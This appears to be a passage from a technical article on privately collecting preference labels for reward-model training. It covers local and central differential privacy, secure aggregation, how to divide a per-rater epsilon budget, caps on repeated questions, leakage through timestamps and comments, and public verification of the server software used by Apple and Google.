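A developer could collect preference labels privately by having each rater's device randomly flip some of them before sending them, as in the local model. Apple started with the local model to learn which kinds of photos people take at popular places. It reports in *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* that this required so much noise that it could discover only the most prominent signal.

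Apple's solution was to add less noise on each device and hide the individual reports by secure aggregation. Each device splits its noisy report into two shares, each meaningless without the other, and sends them to separate servers. Each server adds up its shares and publishes the total only if enough devices took part (Apple used groups of 150,000). Combining the two totals gives the noisy count for the whole group. Reading an individual report requires both servers' keys, so if a developer runs both servers, protection against that developer depends on how well it keeps the keys apart.

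A trainer could fit the linear reward model that Chowdhury and colleagues study using only totals, although Apple doesn't discuss this use. If the trainer knows the prompts and answers, the labels enter the log-loss only through the sum of y × x over all comparisons, where y is 1 if the person prefers answer A and 0 if they prefer B, and x is the difference between the two answers' features. The servers could compute that sum once, and the trainer would never need an individual label. If all of a network's layers changed during training, the servers would have to compute a new sum at every step.

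Secure hardware allows more complicated training, with as little noise as the central model. But raters have to trust the manufacturer, and Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as a program's timing or memory access pattern. Ordinary servers are the simplest option, but staff, thieves or courts could obtain the true labels.

### How to spend a total epsilon of 4

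Under basic composition, the epsilons of one person's labels add up, so the developer has to set a total per person and divide it among that person's labels. If the total is 4 and the rater's device flips her labels at random, she can give four labels at epsilon = 1 or forty at epsilon = 0.1.

The table compares these plans with two others. The fourth column converts each rater's reports into true labels, using the general multiple for the local model. The last column gives the typical error when the true share is 80%, with 1,000 raters and independent labels.

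| Labels per rater | Epsilon per label | Reports that are true | Worth in true labels | Typical error, 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 0.93 | 1.3 points |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 1.16 | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 0.85 | 1.6 points |
| 40 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.10 | 5.0 points |

Four labels at epsilon = 1 give the trainer more than eight times as much information as forty at epsilon = 0.1, and take a tenth of the rater's time. When epsilon is small, the information in a report shrinks with the square of epsilon, so dividing the same privacy budget among ten times as many labels loses about nine-tenths of the information. Forty labels per rater cover more pairs of answers, but with 1,000 raters, those 40,000 reports would carry only as much information as about 100 true labels, compared with about 850 for the 4,000 reports from four labels each.

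The most efficient epsilon per label is about 2.2 when raters are evenly divided on a question, and somewhat higher when most favor one answer. If the total epsilon is smaller than that, the developer should use all of it on one label.

Collecting forty labels at epsilon = 0.1 is more private in practice than collecting four at epsilon = 1, although both plans have a total epsilon of 4. If all of a rater's choices express the same opinion on taxes, someone who guesses that opinion from the majority of her reports will be right 62% of the time with forty labels and 82% with four. With four labels, there is a 29% chance that every report matches her opinion, which would raise the guesser's confidence from 50% to 98%. Forty matching reports would have the same effect, but they almost never occur. Basic composition counts only this worst case, in which every report matches. The more refined formula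 that Teku and colleagues give hardly changes the comparison, since at a delta of one in a million it raises the epsilon for each of the forty labels only from 0.1 to 0.107.

### Caps and repeated questions

A limit on total privacy loss gives little protection if the developer keeps renewing it. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) found that Apple's software limited epsilon to 1 or 2 for each item it sent, but allowed a total of up to 16 across four applications and renewed that allowance every day. Access Now, a digital rights organization, pointed out that privacy loss could therefore grow without limit over time. A device that used its full allowance for the three months Apple said it kept the data would reach a total epsilon of about 1,440. Access Now credited Apple with storing no identifying data and not trying to link reports to users,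 so an attacker would first have to work out which reports came from the same user.

The developer therefore needs a lifetime cap on labels, or a long period before it renews the budget. A cap discards data from the most active users but also stops them from dominating the reward model. If the software keeps only each person's first four labels, the data will come mostly from people's first days with the product. Choosing labels at random avoids this, and Apple's photo system similarly uses one random photo from each device. The selection must not depend on which answer the rater preferred, or it could reveal her label.

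The software also has to count labels per person. Someone with a phone and a laptop would get two privacy budgets if each device counted separately, but a shared count requires an account or some other link between the devices.

If the developer shows a rater the same pair of answers again, the software should reuse its first random report, for the same reason that it flips each label only once. It should do so even if she has changed her mind. If it drew a new report only after a change, a different report would prove that her preference had changed. Reusing reports prevents the developer from learning about real changes of opinion or using repeated questions to check whether raters are consistent. The software may not recognize reworded questions, so it should count her answers to them against her privacy budget like any other label.

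### What the developer receives with the label

Randomly flipping a preference label doesn't protect it if the developer can learn the true label another way. If a user compares two answers in a chatbot and the conversation continues from the one she picked, the developer can tell which she chose even if the feedback software flips the label before sending it. The developer could avoid this by continuing from a randomly chosen answer, which would annoy users, or by collecting comparisons outside users' chatbot conversations.

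Borrowing from Apple's method, a developer could use synthetic prompts. These reveal nothing about the rater, so label DP would be enough, but the reward model would learn less about the questions users really ask. To train on those real questions, the developer would need tuple-level DP and would have to accept a larger loss of accuracy.

Choosing the pairs gives the developer some control over what it can learn. In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) audited a voting method similar to Apple's. They replaced about 1% of the candidate texts with probes derived from a known test text, then measured how much the votes revealed about that text. Natural-language probes revealed far less than the privacy guarantee allows, while random-string probes came closest to the limit. A developer could likewise write a pair of answers to reveal one rater's opinion on the tax. Epsilon would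 still limit what her report revealed, but she could no longer rely on a vague question for extra protection.

Timestamps can identify a user even after the user ID is removed, because the developer's logs may show who was using the chatbot when a label arrived. The software can send labels in delayed batches with only the date, but this slows feedback on a faulty model. Even then, the developer may learn that a particular user gave a label. Hiding this would require random reports from everyone who didn't click, and if only 5% of users click, those reports would far outnumber and obscure the real ones.

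Free-text comments are the hardest to protect. If a rater writes "I'm glad it supports the new school", the comment reveals which answer she preferred even if her label is flipped. A developer can remove the comment box and lose the explanations, or store comments without the label and disclose that the comments are unprotected. A third option is Google's system, in which a language model inside secure hardware categorizes the comments and the system releases only noisy counts.

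### Who can check the code

Apple writes that it built its early local protections into the operating system so that researchers could verify its claims by reverse-engineering the code, as the 2017 study did. Checking code on a web page is harder, because the developer can change it at any time or send different code to different users.

Inspecting a device can't reveal what happens on a server. In Google's system, a phone uploads data only if the server's key-management software and the rules for using the data appear in a public log, which prevents Google from showing different rules to different users. The rules set epsilon, delta and the number of times an upload can contribute to a result. Anyone can compare the software with its published source code.

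Google and Apple have built similar checks into services that answer users' requests. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) describes a tamper-proof public record of Google's server software and an independent audit. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), Apple will publish for inspection all the programs that run on its service. Neither service collects preference labels, but a developer could use the same kind of infrastructure to flip labels or train a reward model and let outsiders verify the noise.
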